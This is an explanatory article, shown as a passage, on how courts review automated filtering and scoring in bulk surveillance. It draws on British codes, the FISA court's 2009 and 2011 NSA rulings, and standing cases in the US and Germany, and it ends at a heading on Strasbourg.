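# Judicial review of automated analysis in state surveillance when no human decision is recorded

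## How machines select intercepted communications, and what a court needs in order to review them

Bulk interception is the collection of communications from a cable or network without first choosing individual targets. Intelligence agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and several other countries practise it, and the volumes are so large that software does nearly all the sorting. The software discards much of what the cable carries, matches the rest against lists of addresses and keywords, and increasingly scores, labels, links and summarises what is left. "Automated analysis" covers the matching and all the later steps that a machine performs without a person inspecting the intercepted data.

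Judicial review is a court's examination of whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it acted wisely. Courts developed it by reviewing particular decisions that officials had made for reasons, so it fits machines badly. The Law Commission, which proposes reforms to the law of England and Wales, wrote in its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) that judicial review is "not well-suited" to scrutinising automated decisions, and that working out a legal framework for them is arguably the most significant current challenge in public law. The Commission was writing about the whole public sector. Surveillance is a harder case than most because the work is secret and many of the machine steps produce nothing that would ordinarily be called a decision. Courts, tribunals and inspectors have been dealing with errors in automated surveillance systems since at least 2009.

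### The path of one e-mail

Suppose someone in Marseille emails a cousin in Karachi, and the email crosses a cable that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, can access. Britain is a convenient example because a detailed official description exists in *Investigatory Powers Bill* (Anderson, 2016), a review of the agencies' bulk powers by the then Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation. The review lists three stages (collection, filtering and selection for examination), and the European Court of Human Rights later used four. Newer kinds of analysis make it useful to divide the process into more stages.

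GCHQ staff first choose which communication links to tap, based on the likely intelligence value of the traffic. The global internet had about 100,000 such links in 2015, and a single transatlantic cable could carry 47 of them. A minister issues a warrant, which a Judicial Commissioner (a serving or former senior judge) must approve, so this step is well documented. Under Britain's current *Interception of communications code of practice*, the warrant should describe the communications it covers and state the purposes for which staff may later examine them. No one selects individual e-mails at this stage. The typical error is collecting too much. For example, two people in Birmingham may write to each other through a foreign server, so that their messages travel over a tapped link.

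The next step is filtering, the automatic discarding of intercepted data before anyone can search it. The network has broken the e-mail into packets, which may have taken different routes, so the software first has to find and reassemble them. It then applies rules that staff have written and discards the traffic least likely to be useful. Agencies do not publish their log formats, but software of this kind ordinarily records volumes and the version of the rules in force. It does not log each discarded message, because that would defeat the purpose of discarding it. A filter can fail by discarding something valuable or by letting through something that the law required it to remove. Both are false negatives, because the software failed to catch a message it should have caught.

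The system matches the remaining intercepted data against selectors, which are terms such as e-mail addresses, phone numbers or keywords. Anderson described two processes. One compares traffic with a list of "strong" selectors (phone numbers, addresses) almost in real time, keeps the matches, and discards everything else after holding it briefly. The other runs on far fewer links and looks for combinations of three or four weaker criteria, because a combination produces fewer false positives, meaning communications or people that the machine flags wrongly. A matching log would typically hold a time, a selector's identification number and a link. Matches can be wrong for mundane reasons, such as an analyst mistyping a digit or a phone operator reissuing a suspect's old number to someone else.

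Still, a selector is about the easiest part of the process to review, because someone put it on the list and can be asked why. *Algorithmic surveillance* (Murphy, 2017) describes the older German system, in which the monitoring order had to list the search terms so that an independent commission could supervise them.

That advantage shrinks at the next step, when a statistical model scores or labels the message. If the cousin in Karachi has been in touch with three people under suspicion, the model might give the e-mail a score of 0.83 and the label "procurement". The log records the model's version, the score, the label and the time, but no reason of the kind an official would have. Murphy cites the legal scholar Douwe Korff's warning that systems which keep refining their own criteria "lose the link" with the simple selectors they started from. *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in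 the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023) adds that the output of such a model is inherently uncertain, and that results can feed back into what an agency collects next. The label may be wrong, and the database may merge two people into one, such as two men with the same name or a father and son who share a laptop.

It is hard to establish how much of this the agencies do. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in November 2026, concludes that their tools can likely analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movement and identify targets. The group carefully inferred these capabilities from leaks, procurement notices and public statements, but its list falls short of a full inventory.

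The system then stores the e-mail in a searchable index, along with its label and links. It records when the e-mail arrived and, ideally, when it must be deleted. Most errors at this stage come from earlier stages. An analyst may search by a label that is wrong, and a wrong link pulls in a stranger's messages. The other risk is keeping data too long. Anderson notes that the official who inspected British interception for 2013 found no long-term hoarding of unselected content, but was not yet satisfied with some of the agencies' retention periods for communications data (the who, when and where of a message).

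People first become involved at selection for examination, which means choosing which intercepted material a person will read, look at or listen to. According to Anderson, people never look at the vast majority of what the systems collect. British rules require a record at this point. The earlier code, which the European Court of Human Rights quoted in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, required analysts to write down what they wanted to see and why before opening it. It also required agencies to build systems that, as far as possible, block access until the record exists. There was an exception for checking the systems themselves. American law draws its own line between machine processing and a query that staff must justify.

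An analyst can search too widely or trust the ranking too much. Psychologists call the second error automation bias, and *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) treats it as a legal problem in its own right.

The final step is the report, which an analyst writes or a language model drafts. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6 said their services were using AI for tasks including summarisation. A report normally carries a date and an author or responsible desk. If the cousin asked about fertiliser for the family farm and the summary refers to acquiring chemical precursors, the official who receives it cannot notice the error, because they see only the summary, not the e-mail.

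### What judicial review examines

Before a court will hear a claim for judicial review against a public body, the claimant must establish standing by showing some effect on them personally. Claimants usually challenge a decision, though courts also review policies and failures to act. In Britain, a specialist tribunal hears most such claims against the intelligence agencies and applies the same principles as an ordinary court.

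There are few grounds for judicial review. Sales (2025), a serving justice of the UK Supreme Court, set them out in *AI and Public Law*, a talk to government lawyers. The public body may have lacked the legal power to act, ignored something relevant, relied on something irrelevant, or used its power for the wrong purpose. It may have followed an unfair procedure, or reached a result outside the range of reasonable responses, which lawyers call irrationality. In some cases, especially those involving human rights, the court also asks whether the measure was proportionate, meaning whether its aim justified the intrusion.

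In judicial review, judges mostly read written evidence and seldom hear witnesses or order a public body to hand over documents. They rely instead on the body's duty of candour, which requires it to explain fully the facts that matter to the case. Public bodies have no general duty to give reasons for a decision, but statute or fairness sometimes imposes one. In the leading case, on how long prisoners must serve, the House of Lords required the Home Secretary to show "how his mind is working". If the claimant wins, the court can quash the decision, order the body to take it again, forbid a course of action or simply declare it unlawful, but it rarely awards damages.

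"How his mind is working" is where the trouble starts, though it does not affect every ground equally.

Of the grounds for judicial review, lack of legal power is least affected by the absence of a recorded human decision, because a court can compare what a system does with what the statute permits without asking what anyone was thinking. However, Sales warned against assuming that a power a statute gives to a minister, and by implication to the minister's officials, extends to an automated system. It is also unsettled when a machine's output counts as a "decision" in law.

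Relevance is the hardest ground of review to apply to automated selection. *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* (Williams, 2021) gives the example of a marketing company that found HP Sauce was the top brand among people who had voted for Brexit. A model might use sauce purchases to predict votes fairly well, but a human official who gave them as a reason would sound absurd. A similar problem could arise with the e-mail to Karachi if its score depends partly on the time of day the sender wrote it. A court that asks what the agency took into account would get a list of correlations, and the law has no settled way of deciding which of them are relevant.

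Irrationality is a weak ground for challenging a single match. If the software finds the dentist's phone number because it is on the list, the software has worked correctly and the mistake is in the list. A claimant could instead challenge the choice to use a poor system, but the court would then have to decide how to measure "poor", and Williams shows that the available measures can give conflicting results.

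The rules on fair procedure do not help either. In this branch of law, bias means having a stake in the outcome, and a program has none. People can use the right to be heard only if they know there is something to respond to, and secret surveillance prevents them from knowing, whether a human or a program selects the communications.

Officials with discretion must also stay open to exceptions. Sales suggested that this rule may limit AI to flagging cases for a human to consider. Interception already works that way in principle. The difficulty is that nobody considers the messages that aren't flagged.

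Proportionality is easier to apply to automated selection, because a court can assess a whole system without identifying the individual who chose a given message. Janjeva and colleagues propose six factors for assessing it: datasets, results, human inspection, tool design, data management, and timelines and resources. Only human inspection concerns a person looking at the material. Their framework is based on 14 participants, drawn largely from government and law enforcement, so it shows what practitioners think is workable, not what a court would accept. Anderson reports that some critics deny that anyone can meaningfully assess proportionality at the level of a bulk system.

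Williams points out, however, that people who build a system on explicit rules must write down choices that an official would make vaguely or unconsciously, so a court may have more to review than before. The same can be true of the labels people attach to training data. In an earlier lecture, *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, Sales (2024) suggested a stronger remedy: if a public body cannot explain how its system works, courts may have to presume that the decision was unlawful and send it back for a human to retake.

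Retaking the decision seems workable for a refused visa, because the application still exists and an official can look at it again. It is much less clear what retaking would mean for an e-mail that a filter discarded in seconds. British courts have also had little practice, since very few disputes over AI in British administration have reached a full judicial decision, as a post on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment observes.

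### Approval, later review and inspection

Judges and quasi-judicial bodies can enter the picture at different moments, and it matters a good deal which one.

Under the British *Interception of communications code of practice*, a Judicial Commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions that a warrant is necessary and proportionate before any interception, applying the principles of judicial review. This produces a recorded decision by an identifiable official, with reasons that a court can later examine. A bulk warrant lasts six months and can be renewed. It must state the "operational purposes" for which staff may select material, but the code expects most bulk warrants to list the full range of them, on the ground that useful traffic for many purposes travels together. The Commissioner therefore approves a system, and nobody could have stated in the application whether that system would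 later mislabel a particular person's e-mail.

Ex post review is the examination of surveillance by a court, tribunal or inspector after it has happened. In principle it can cover individual messages, provided that someone complains or inspects and there is still material to examine.

An oversight body, meaning an independent authority that inspects intelligence agencies or hears complaints about them, can inspect a whole system by sampling cases, without waiting for a complaint. The British one is the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO). IPCO's *Bulk powers* describes inspectors choosing some GCHQ cases beforehand and finding others by going directly into the computer systems that staff use to request and approve their work. Since 2020 they have also examined search criteria in detail. But requests and approvals record what people did, so a sample drawn from them will not include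 a machine error that never led to a request.

Looney (2023) makes a related criticism in *Bulk Surveillance Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, arguing that the safeguards in European human rights law concentrate on the beginning and end of an operation and neglect the middle, where agencies examine and combine the data. The path of the e-mail supports this, at least for records. People record their reasons when they sign the warrant, add the selector and open the message, but the steps in between leave only time stamps.

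### A worked example with invented numbers

Real figures on how often such a system is wrong are secret, but a hypothetical example shows that most flagged messages can be irrelevant even when error rates are low. Suppose a machine scans 10 million messages, of which 1,000 are relevant to an investigation. It detects 90% of the relevant messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the irrelevant ones. It would then flag 900 relevant messages and about 10,000 irrelevant ones, so about 92% of the flagged messages would be irrelevant.

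| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,999 | 10,899 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,989,001 | 9,989,101 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

The machine finds 900 of the 1,000 relevant messages. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,000 irrelevant ones, which is about 10,000. So only 900 of the 10,899 flagged messages, or roughly 8%, are relevant. This share is the system's *precision*. An analyst reading the flagged messages would read about eleven irrelevant ones for each relevant one. Precision is this low even though nothing has malfunctioned, because irrelevant messages outnumber relevant ones by almost ten thousand to one.

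Overall accuracy is 99.9%, and an agency could cite that figure to a court in good faith. But a machine that flagged nothing would be 99.99% accurate, so a judge needs to know which measure the agency is using. Tightening the criteria reduces false positives but increases the number of missed messages. If an extra condition cuts the false positive rate to 0.01% but lowers detection to 80%, precision rises to about 44% and the number of missed messages doubles to 200. Someone has to choose between those settings, and could at least record and defend that choice.

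The log entry for a wrongly flagged message might read: 02:14:07, model 7, message 5518302, score 0.83, "procurement", stored. The entry does not record a decision, and the sender is not told. If an analyst later opens the message and sees that it is harmless, there will be a record of that access, but the label remains if nobody opens it.

The 100 misses are in a way a worse problem, because no analyst, sender or inspector knows about them. They are scattered among nearly ten million unflagged messages, about one in 100,000. An inspector who sampled 1,000 unflagged messages at random would have around a 1% chance of finding even one miss. This assumes that the system has kept the unflagged messages, and near-real-time matching does not keep them.

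A similar problem arose in *Bridges*, a court challenge to South Wales Police's use of facial recognition. The judges at first instance heard that the system had produced 290 alerts over about a year, of which 82 were correct and 208 were wrong, a precision of 28%. Williams points out that nobody knew who had passed the cameras without setting off an alert, because the police deleted those people's data immediately. The Court of Appeal accepted that the deletion protected privacy, but recognised that no one could properly test the software for bias without the data. Discarding intercepted messages quickly likewise protects the people who sent them, but destroys the evidence of what the filter got wrong.

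### Three questions

Whether a court can do anything about a machine error in surveillance depends, then, on three questions.

A court needs an act it can review. This might be the match itself, the entry of a selector on a list, the choice of a threshold, the warrant, or the design of the whole system. As the court looks beyond the single message toward the whole system, it finds more human choices but learns less about what happened to any one person.

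A court needs someone who can bring the case. In the worked example, about 10,000 messages are wrongly flagged, but none of the senders has a reason to consult a lawyer. Unless the law relaxes its requirement that claimants prove they were affected, or allows an inspector to bring the case, the error may be obvious from the agency's own computers but never come before a judge.

A court also needs a record that would show any error. *Judicial Review Evidence in the Era of the Digital State* treats proof as a precondition for everything else in public law, since a legal rule is of little use to someone who cannot show a breach. Sales expects claimants against automated systems to rely on design documents, training manuals and expert witnesses, and wonders whether they will have to prove that an entire system is flawed to challenge one result successfully. A claimant against an intelligence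 agency will rarely see any of those documents, so much depends on what the agency chose to log, how long it kept the log, and who else may read it.

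## 2009–2011: an American court finds machine errors it had not been told about

In the United States, one court sees an agency's account of its own systems because the agency needs the court's approval to run them. Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to rule on applications for surveillance that gathers foreign intelligence. Federal judges serve on it alongside their ordinary work. They sit in secret and usually hear only from the government. They had no outside adviser in 2009 or 2011, though they have sometimes appointed one since. Georgetown Law records, for example, that they appointed the lawyer Amy Jeffress in a review of the government's 2021 applications.

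By 2009 the court was approving whole surveillance programmes as well as warrants against particular targets. With each programme it approved "minimisation procedures", which limit what an agency may collect, keep, search and pass on about Americans. According to ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications* (2023), a statement by the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, the court reviews both the text of these procedures and how agencies have carried them out, including the compliance incidents that the government reports.

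So a judge of this court starts with a written description of the system that the agency supplied in advance, which a judge in an ordinary judicial review of a machine would usually lack. If the system turns out to work differently, the judge can compare its actual operation with that description.

### The alert list

In May 2006 the court began ordering telephone companies to give the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency, a daily copy of their call records. These showed who had called whom and when, but not what anyone said. The order came up for renewal about every 90 days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of American court cases.

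Nearly all the records concerned people nobody suspected of anything, which would ordinarily have been enough for the court to refuse. It approved the programme because officials swore it was vital and offered strict rules on access. Under the main rule, the NSA could search the archive only from a phone number for which it had a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to a specified terrorist group. An official had to be able to state the facts behind the suspicion, and the NSA kept a table of the results.

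The alert list included identifiers that had not passed that test. Each day, software compared the incoming records with this list of phone numbers and similar identifiers that interested counterterrorism analysts, and alerted them to matches. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), dated 2 March, Judge Reggie Walton noted that only 1,935 of the 17,835 identifiers on the list in mid-January had passed the test. A later internal review by the NSA gives matching figures, with 15,900 unapproved identifiers. Nobody had found the suspicion that the court required for these identifiers, which made up 89% of the list. Some of those identifiers had failed the test when NSA staff applied it.

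The extent of the harm is less clear. When an approved number produced a match, the software traced that number's contacts through the stored records, but when an unapproved number did, it only alerted an analyst, who could then consider whether there were grounds for suspicion. The Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009) maintains that none of the 275 reports the NSA had issued from the programme began with a search from an unapproved number. In one case, though, an alert on an unapproved number led a supervisor to approve it, and the eventual report gave the FBI 11 new numbers. From January 2008 the alerts also showed analysts the American phone number involved, which the system had previously hidden.

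The system began to drift from the court's rules almost at once. On 25 May 2006, the day after the first order, NSA staff sent the agency's lawyers draft procedures for the alerts. A careful reader could have worked out that the list would mix approved and unapproved numbers. The lawyers agreed to the draft the same day, adding a reminder that analysts needed grounds for suspicion before they searched the archive. The court's order restricted access to "archived data", and at the NSA that phrase meant data in the analysts' databases, after all the steps that make raw collection usable. On this reading, comparing new records with a list on their way in was not access at all. (The court has had to draw a similar line, between processing and querying, in its rulings since 2023.)

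The NSA's first report to the court, in August, contained the false description. A lawyer who misunderstood the alert list wrote the draft and e-mailed it to colleagues on a Saturday, asking them to make sure that everything in it was "absolutely true". It said that the numbers on the list had passed the test, except for some domestic numbers added by a separate route. The main reviewer on the operational side noticed that the draft left out the unapproved part of the list, but thought it legally correct because the software never traced contacts from an unapproved number. The NSA repeated the description in every report up to December 2008. The December report also misstated the size of the list as 27,090 identifiers, a figure that came from the separate table of approvals.

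Walton thought the NSA's interpretation of "archived data" "strains credulity". The agency decided where to store incoming records and when to archive them, so under that interpretation it could also have decided when the rule applied.

He had also asked why the programme's overseers had missed the problem. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, answered in a sworn declaration attached to the Department of Justice memorandum that they had concentrated on how staff judged suspicion and on analysts' searches, both steps carried out by people. The NSA's inspector general had suggested in April 2006 that the court's order should spell out the alert process, but nobody acted on this. When the inspector general's office studied the programme later that year, it accepted an assurance that all the numbers on the list had been approved.

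Alexander also admitted that no one person had fully understood how the system was built. Courts that review secret programmes depend on sworn statements from officials who know the facts, and here no such official existed. Walton concluded that nobody inside or outside the NSA could say with adequate certainty whether it was following the rules. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts had searched the phone records without realising it, using 2,373 foreign identifiers that nobody had first checked for grounds for suspicion.

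The government asked the court to leave the programme alone. It pointed out that nobody had meant to deceive the judges, that it had switched the alert list off and that it was strengthening oversight. Walton did not trust technical fixes on their own. The NSA had shut the alert list down because staff loaded the wrong list while trying to repair it in January. In a separate case before another judge, a filter meant to prevent excessive collection had not worked since its site opened in July 2008.

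He let the daily collection continue because the government insisted it was vital, but barred the NSA from searching the records for intelligence without the court's permission in each case. Every request had to name the identifier and give the facts behind the suspicion. In an emergency that threatened life, the NSA could search first and tell the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day. Before asking for normal access again, it had to finish reviewing the entire system and swear that its technical fixes had passed tests.

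The court had needed no individual decision to find a violation, because it could compare how the software worked with what the orders allowed. But to regain control, it required a separate written decision for each number.

Similar checks found worse problems in the NSA's bulk collection of internet metadata, which also ran under the court's orders. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *FISA Docket PR-TT ---- (Walton, J.) (May 2009)* notes that the government began reporting these problems after the court ordered it to investigate. The government eventually admitted that virtually every record contained some data that the court had never authorised the NSA to collect, and that this had been true since 2004.

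### Messages that came in bundles

The court's next surprise concerned the content of communications. Section 702, enacted in 2008, allows the NSA to target foreigners outside the United States without individual warrants. The court approves the categories of intelligence and the procedures, normally once a year, but not the individual targets. The NSA gets most of this material from internet companies. About 9% of the internet communications came from "upstream" collection, which intercepts traffic as it crosses the network. Upstream equipment searched for a target's selectors, such as an e-mail address, anywhere in a message, so it also collected messages between other people that merely mentioned one.

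On 2 May 2011, while the court was considering the latest renewal, the government sent it a letter headed as a "clarification". The government explained that the equipment took whole "transactions" rather than single messages. A transaction is a set of packets that a device on the internet handles as a unit, and it could hold many messages. For example, if a webmail service sent a user a page showing an inbox, and one message on the page mentioned a target's address, the equipment could take the entire page. It generally could not tell a transaction holding many messages from one holding a single message.

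Judge John Bates sent the government written questions and later follow-ups. He met senior Justice Department officials in July and told them he still had serious concerns. He extended the deadline three times before ruling, and the collection continued throughout. His findings are in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of 3 October 2011.

The most useful result of his questions was an estimate of how many bundles contained domestic communications. In the first half of 2011 the NSA had collected about 13.25 million transactions upstream, too many to read, so its staff examined a random sample of 50,440 by hand. About 90% of the sample were single messages, which they set aside, and 5,081 were bundles. Ten of the bundles contained at least one wholly domestic communication, meaning one whose sender and recipients were all in the United States. At that rate, the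 NSA would have collected about 2,600 such bundles in the six months. Because ten is a small number to extrapolate from, the NSA gave a range of 996 to 4,965.

When Bates asked about the single messages, the Department of Justice (2011) argued that domestic messages should be no more common there than among the bundles. Bates applied the rate for bundles, ten in 5,081 or 0.197%, to the roughly 11.9 million single messages, which gave about 23,000 domestic messages in six months.

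| | What the sample showed | Estimate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bundles with a wholly domestic message | 10 of 5,081 bundles | 2,000–10,000 |
| Single wholly domestic messages | No count made | Up to 46,000 |
| Bundles whose main user the NSA could not identify or locate | 224 of 5,081 bundles | 97,000–140,000 |

When the opinion became public, newspapers added the first two rows together. The Japan Times' *NSA email collection violated law* (2013) reported as many as 56,000 wholly domestic communications a year. Most of that total is an upper limit based on an assumption, and only the figure for bundles rests on a count. Bates himself was not always careful about this difference. He writes in a footnote that the NSA "may" be acquiring up to 46,000 single domestic messages a year, but in the main text that it "likely" acquires tens of thousands.

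The sample also left out transactions that the NSA had already deleted, as the Department of Justice (2011) acknowledged in a letter that September. Staff could not determine whether 224 of the bundles contained domestic messages, even after reading them in full. Bates accepted that the number was probably small but declined to assume it was zero.

Still, the exercise shows what a court can learn about a machine if it can order a large enough sample. A sample of 1,000 transactions would have had less than a one-in-five chance of containing any of the domestic bundles. The error was also easier to find because the NSA had collected too much, so the evidence was in its own databases.

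### Whether a machine can collect by accident

Section 702 forbids the intentional collection of wholly domestic communications. The government argued that it had collected them by accident, through a "failure" of its technical safeguards. Bates disagreed, because the NSA had set the equipment to take any transaction containing a selector. When it took one with a domestic message inside, it was "functioning precisely as it is intended". In law, people generally intend a result if they act knowing that it is substantially certain to follow, and the NSA now knew from a sample that its equipment would collect domestic messages. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court could therefore treat the machine's predictable output as the agency's intentional act, without looking for an officer who had chosen any of the messages.

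Bates still upheld the NSA's targeting procedures. The statute's prohibition covers only communications whose sender and recipients are all "known at the time of the acquisition" to be in the United States, and Bates applied this test to each message separately. The NSA's equipment could not determine those locations at the moment of collection, so the prohibition never applied. He accepted this conclusion although he thought the NSA had in practice "circumvented the spirit" of the law. The result is uncomfortable because it lets an agency comply with a rule about what is known of a message by using equipment that can determine very little.

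Bates ruled against the NSA on how it handled the bundles after collecting them. Under its proposed procedures, an analyst who opened a bundle had to assess only the message he or she wanted to use. If the analyst noticed a wholly domestic message, the NSA would delete the entire bundle. Otherwise the whole bundle stayed in the database for at least five years, with no mark to warn the next analyst. The statute required procedures reasonably designed to minimise the retention of information about Americans, but Bates found that the NSA's procedures tended to maximise it.

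Bates also held that the arrangement violated the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. The government stressed that the protected messages were a tiny share of some 26.5 million transactions a year. Bates agreed that the share mattered but said the absolute number did too, and he called tens of thousands of private messages "a very large number". He was mostly concerned about people who had neither written to a target nor mentioned one, but whose messages had travelled in the same bundle as someone else's.

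Bates based both rulings against the NSA on the design of its procedures. He asked whether the agency had shown that it could not do better, and suggested measures it might have tried, such as marking the bundles, keeping them for less time or restricting them to specially trained staff. He did not need to know whose messages they were. He gave the government 30 days to correct the deficiencies or stop collecting the bundles concerned.

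The government considered an appeal but changed its procedures instead, according to the national security law site Lawfare. The NSA would now separate the riskiest bundles, including those whose main user it could not locate. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's ruling of 30 November, a specially trained analyst had to establish that such a bundle contained no wholly domestic messages before other analysts could see it. If it contained any, the NSA had to destroy the bundle. Bundles that passed kept a permanent mark. The NSA also cut the normal retention period for upstream material from five years to two, as the court noted the following year. Bates approved these changes less than two months after his first ruling. The equipment still collected bundles, and the new safeguard again depended on a person's decision after collection.

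### How the errors reached the court

The court discovered neither problem by itself. In January 2009, Justice Department lawyers visiting the NSA for a briefing asked how the alert list worked, and thought the answer did not match what the court had been told. They confirmed this by e-mail and notified the court within a week. Department staff had attended at least eight earlier oversight sessions on the programme, and nothing suggests the matter came up at any of them. By January 2009 the unauthorised comparisons had been running every day for more than two and a half years. The bundles went back further, to before the court first approved collection under Section 702 in 2008.

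Walton acknowledged that the court "must rely heavily on the government" to monitor a programme of this scale. Bates counted the disclosure about the bundles as the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major programme. He still applied the usual presumption that officials carry out their duties properly when he accepted that the NSA was not using the bundles to target anyone new.

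But the NSA examined the sample and did the count to address Bates's concerns. Until then, the government had asserted that it had never found a wholly domestic communication in its upstream collection. It had disclosed how the equipment worked without knowing what the equipment had collected. The court could press for answers without anyone bringing a complaint, because the government needed its approval to continue the collection.

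None of the people whose calls or messages the NSA had handled took part in either case. They did not know about the proceedings, and if they had, American rules on standing would have been a serious obstacle to taking part. The government released Bates's opinion only in August 2013, after the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked documents about the agency's programmes. More of the case file was released through a freedom of information lawsuit, and the *New York Times* reporter Savage (2017) posted some of it online in *Some newly declass’d FISA Court stuff from the 2011 Bates MCT/702 case*.

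By the time the opinion became public, the NSA had deleted much of the evidence. American law makes it a crime for people to use information they know came from unauthorised surveillance, and in April 2012 the agency told the court that it would purge all the upstream data it could identify as collected before the new procedures. Lawfare reports that Bates later recorded the purge as complete.

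## 2013–2017: complaints from people who could not show that a machine had selected them

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had copied at the NSA. The documents described Prism, under which the agency obtained data from American internet companies; the upstream collection that Judge Bates had examined in secret; and Tempora, GCHQ's programme for intercepting traffic on undersea cables. Campaign groups, lawyers and journalists had long suspected that agencies were collecting their messages. They now had programme names and technical descriptions to put in a claim, and several sued.

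But the documents described systems and rarely mentioned the people whose messages had passed through them. A claimant could point to evidence that GCHQ tapped cables, but could not show that the agency had taken a particular e-mail or that a selector had matched it. The agencies would not help either. In *Holding the Balance*, a lecture he gave as president of the tribunal that hears complaints against the British agencies, Singh (2019) quoted a 1988 white paper on the government's policy, which is generally not to confirm true statements about intelligence or deny false ones.

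Unlike the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, other courts required a claimant with standing. These lawsuits therefore began with an argument about whether the agency had handled the claimant's messages at all.

### Proof of harm in the United States

In February 2013, a few months before the leaks, the Supreme Court set the American rule in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had challenged Section 702 because they regularly spoke to foreigners whom the NSA was likely to target. The Court held by five votes to four that they had no standing. Future harm had to be "certainly impending", and the majority listed five things that would all have to happen first. The government would have to target the claimants' contacts, use Section 702 rather than another power, get the surveillance court's approval, succeed in collecting the contacts'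 messages, and pick up messages to or from the claimants in the process. Some claimants had already spent money to avoid surveillance, for example by flying abroad to talk in person. The majority replied that people cannot create standing by paying to avoid a harm that may never come.

The majority said the law could still be challenged because the government must notify criminal defendants when it uses evidence from such surveillance against them. Agron Hasbajrami, whose case later produced a ruling on queries, received such a notice. The notice requirement does not help people whose messages the NSA collected but never used.

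After the leaks, Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, tried to show that it had been surveilled by relying on the volume of its traffic instead of a chain of guesses. In *Wikimedia v. NSA*, filed in 2015, it argued that its users' communications were so numerous and widespread that they crossed every major cable into the country. If the NSA copied and searched the traffic on even one of those cables, it must have handled some of Wikimedia's. An appeals court accepted in 2017 that this was plausible enough for the case to continue. The government then invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would harm national security. In 2021 the same court ended the case. It concluded that Wikimedia had produced enough evidence of standing to need a trial, but that the government could not defend itself without revealing how upstream collection worked.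 The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2023.

### A German lawyer and 37 million hits

Germany's Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) faced the same problem in a case that did not arise from Snowden's disclosures. In February 2012, a parliamentary oversight panel reported on how the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, had searched international traffic in 2010. Niko Härting, a lawyer, learned of this from the press and sued a year later. He had often e-mailed clients and colleagues abroad in 2010, and professional secrecy covered much of this correspondence. The court repeated the panel's figures in its judgment of 28 May 2014, *Urteil BVerwG 6 A 1.13*.

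| Area of risk | Search terms (first / second half of 2010) | Hits | Judged relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| International terrorism | 1,944 / 1,808 | 10,213,329 | 29 |
| Arms and proliferation | 12,843 / 13,304 | 27,079,533 | 180 |
| People smuggling | 313 / 321 | 45,655 | 4 |
| Total | | 37,338,517 | 213 |

BND staff judged about one hit in 175,000 relevant, and only 12 of the 213 relevant items were e-mails. Hits had risen more than fivefold since 2009, while relevant items had fallen from 278 to 213. The panel said spam had contributed to the rise, because search terms can be common topical words that often appear in spam. Härting doubted that spam explained the increase and argued that surveillance on this scale was disproportionate when it produced 12 useful e-mails.

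The court did not reach that argument. A German court can declare state action unlawful only on specific facts that concern the claimant, and the judges wanted to be practically certain that the BND had captured at least one of Härting's e-mails. The BND said it did not know whether it had. None of his messages was among the 213, and the BND had deleted the rest.

The government explained at the hearing that a cable operator sends the BND a copy of the data stream, and that software applies the search terms only afterwards. The judges held that this capture interfered with the secrecy of telecommunications even before any search term matched. That favoured Härting, but it also meant that the terms had no bearing on whether the BND had captured his e-mail, so the judges refused his request to see the full lists. He had hoped to find everyday words such as "atom" or "bomb" in them. The government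 had produced only the list for terrorism, with the terms blacked out.

The search terms deserved scrutiny, because the BND's terrorism searches in 2010 had produced 10.2 million hits, of which 29 were relevant. In 2012, according to figures from Härting's later case about that year, the searches produced 1,804 hits, of which BND staff judged 137 relevant, or about 8%. The terms or the filters had evidently changed, but the judges had no occasion to ask whether the BND should have changed them sooner.

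They also thought it fairly unlikely that the BND had captured anything of Härting's, because the law let it monitor no more than 20% of the capacity of the cables named in the order. Härting suspected that on half-empty cables this could cover far more than 20% of the traffic. The court answered in 2014 that a cap on total capacity still forced the BND to choose among cables. Figures in a later comment on a draft law, which Härting wrote with two co-authors from the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders, support his suspicion. Mihr, Jung and Härting (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts*, put the capacity of the large Frankfurt internet exchange at 200 terabits per second and its peak traffic over five years at 19.64. A fifth of that capacity is 40 terabits per second, about twice the peak.

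Even if the BND captured only a small share of all traffic, it could still be likely to catch something from a particular person. If it captured 1% of messages at random, someone who sent 1,000 messages would have a 99.996% chance of having at least one captured (1 − 0.99^1,000). At 0.1%, the chance would be about 63%. The true figure could be much lower, because e-mails to the same correspondent tend to travel the same route and so are not captured independently. But an American appeals court later found essentially the same argument plausible in Wikimedia's case.

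German law required the BND to log each capture, each comparison with the search terms and each deletion, and these logs might have settled the matter. But the law also required the BND to delete them at the end of the following calendar year. Most of the 2010 logs were therefore due for deletion at the end of 2011, about six weeks before the parliamentary panel published its report. The judges refused to shift the burden of proof to the government, because the BND had destroyed the evidence as the law required.

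### Challenging the law itself in Strasbourg

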